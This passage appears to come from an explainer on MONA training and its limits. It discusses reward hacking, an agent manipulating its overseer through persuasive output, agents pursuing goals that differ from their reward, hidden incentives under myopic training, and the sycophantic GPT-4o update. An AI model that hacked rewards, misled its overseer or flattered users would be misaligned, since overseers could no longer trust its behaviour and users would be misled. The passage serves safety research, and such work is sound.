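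The evidence also comes from tasks that the researchers designed to be hackable. In a fourth task, two agents competed in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so the task couldn't show any benefit from MONA. Farquhar and colleagues would like to see tests on tasks that weren't chosen for their hackability, but said in 2025 that the main team had moved on to other work.

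### Myopic training and myopic thinking

An agent rewarded only for its next step may still think further ahead, as Richard Ngo argued in a 2020 critique that Farquhar and colleagues cite. If the overseer approves actions for their long-term value, an agent that works out long-term consequences will be better at earning approval. It may then plan as far ahead as an ordinarily trained agent.

The equivalence is exact when the approval is fixed. If $M(s,a)$ is the total score that a myopic agent receives for action $a$ in state $s$, an ordinary agent with the reward

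$$R = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

has the same best policy. In take-or-wait, $M$ is 1 for taking and 1.548 for waiting. The formula gives a reward of 1 for taking, which ends the episode, and $1.548 - 0.95 \times 1.629 = 0$ for the first step of waiting. These are the original rewards. Any approval that leads a myopic agent to a dangerous policy therefore has a matching reward that leads an ordinary agent to it, and the same is true of safe policies.

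The main reply is that MONA limits the effect of mistakes. Suppose a designer accidentally gives a reward of 4 to a useless state five steps away. An ordinary agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ values it at $4 \times 0.95^5 = 3.10$ from the start, more than the 1.548 for waiting, and heads towards it. Under MONA, an overseer who wrongly adds 4 to the approval for the last of those five steps changes the agent's incentive only at that step. The agent has no reason to go there unless the overseer also approves of the first four steps.

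The overseer loses that protection by judging early steps on where they imagine those steps lead. An overseer who is wrong about the final state will approve all five steps. Manipulation could succeed the same way. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the full text would persuade the overseer of something false. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and a detailed enough prediction could be just as persuasive as the book.

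The disagreement is about how people evaluate actions. If they can often recognise a sensible step without predicting its consequences in detail, MONA blocks many hacks with moderate drawbacks. If they must predict the outcome accurately to recognise a good step, MONA keeps much of the risk of outcome-based training and loses the real outcome as a check. Farquhar and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a single action offers fewer ways to mislead an evaluator than a long plan does.

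They accept the point about thinking, however. An agent might have goals that differ from its reward and choose an action that commits its later behaviour to those goals. MONA doesn't reward this, but training could still favour an agent that is inclined to do it and is good at the task for other reasons. They consider this a reasonable concern, though they don't think it is bound to happen.

### Incentives that a discount factor of 0 doesn't hide

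Even the claim that training is short-sighted needs checking. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested agents with a discount factor of 0 in a game that each agent plays against its own past choices. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did at the previous step:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
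| defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, so a myopic agent should defect. But an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5.

A simple learning algorithm defected, as intended. But in three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with the same discount factor kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last action usually gets a reward of −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. It can therefore learn that cooperating is about as good as defecting, even though its objective includes no future reward.

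Population-based training caused the problem in another way. This method trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each agent's training was myopic, but agents that consistently cooperated earned more reward and so survived. In a simulated news recommender, the same method improved click predictions but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Some of the improvement came from making the audience easier to predict.

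Krueger and colleagues tried moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. This removed most of the cooperation in the simple tests but didn't work well in the recommender simulation.

A developer who trained several versions of an assistant with MONA and released the one with the best long-term results would add a similar selection step. Before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI compared candidate models by how often users came back, which was this kind of selection on a much smaller scale than population-based training. To keep MONA's protection, a developer would have to limit how much long-term results determine which version is kept, and test the agent's behavior instead of relying on the discount factor in its settings.
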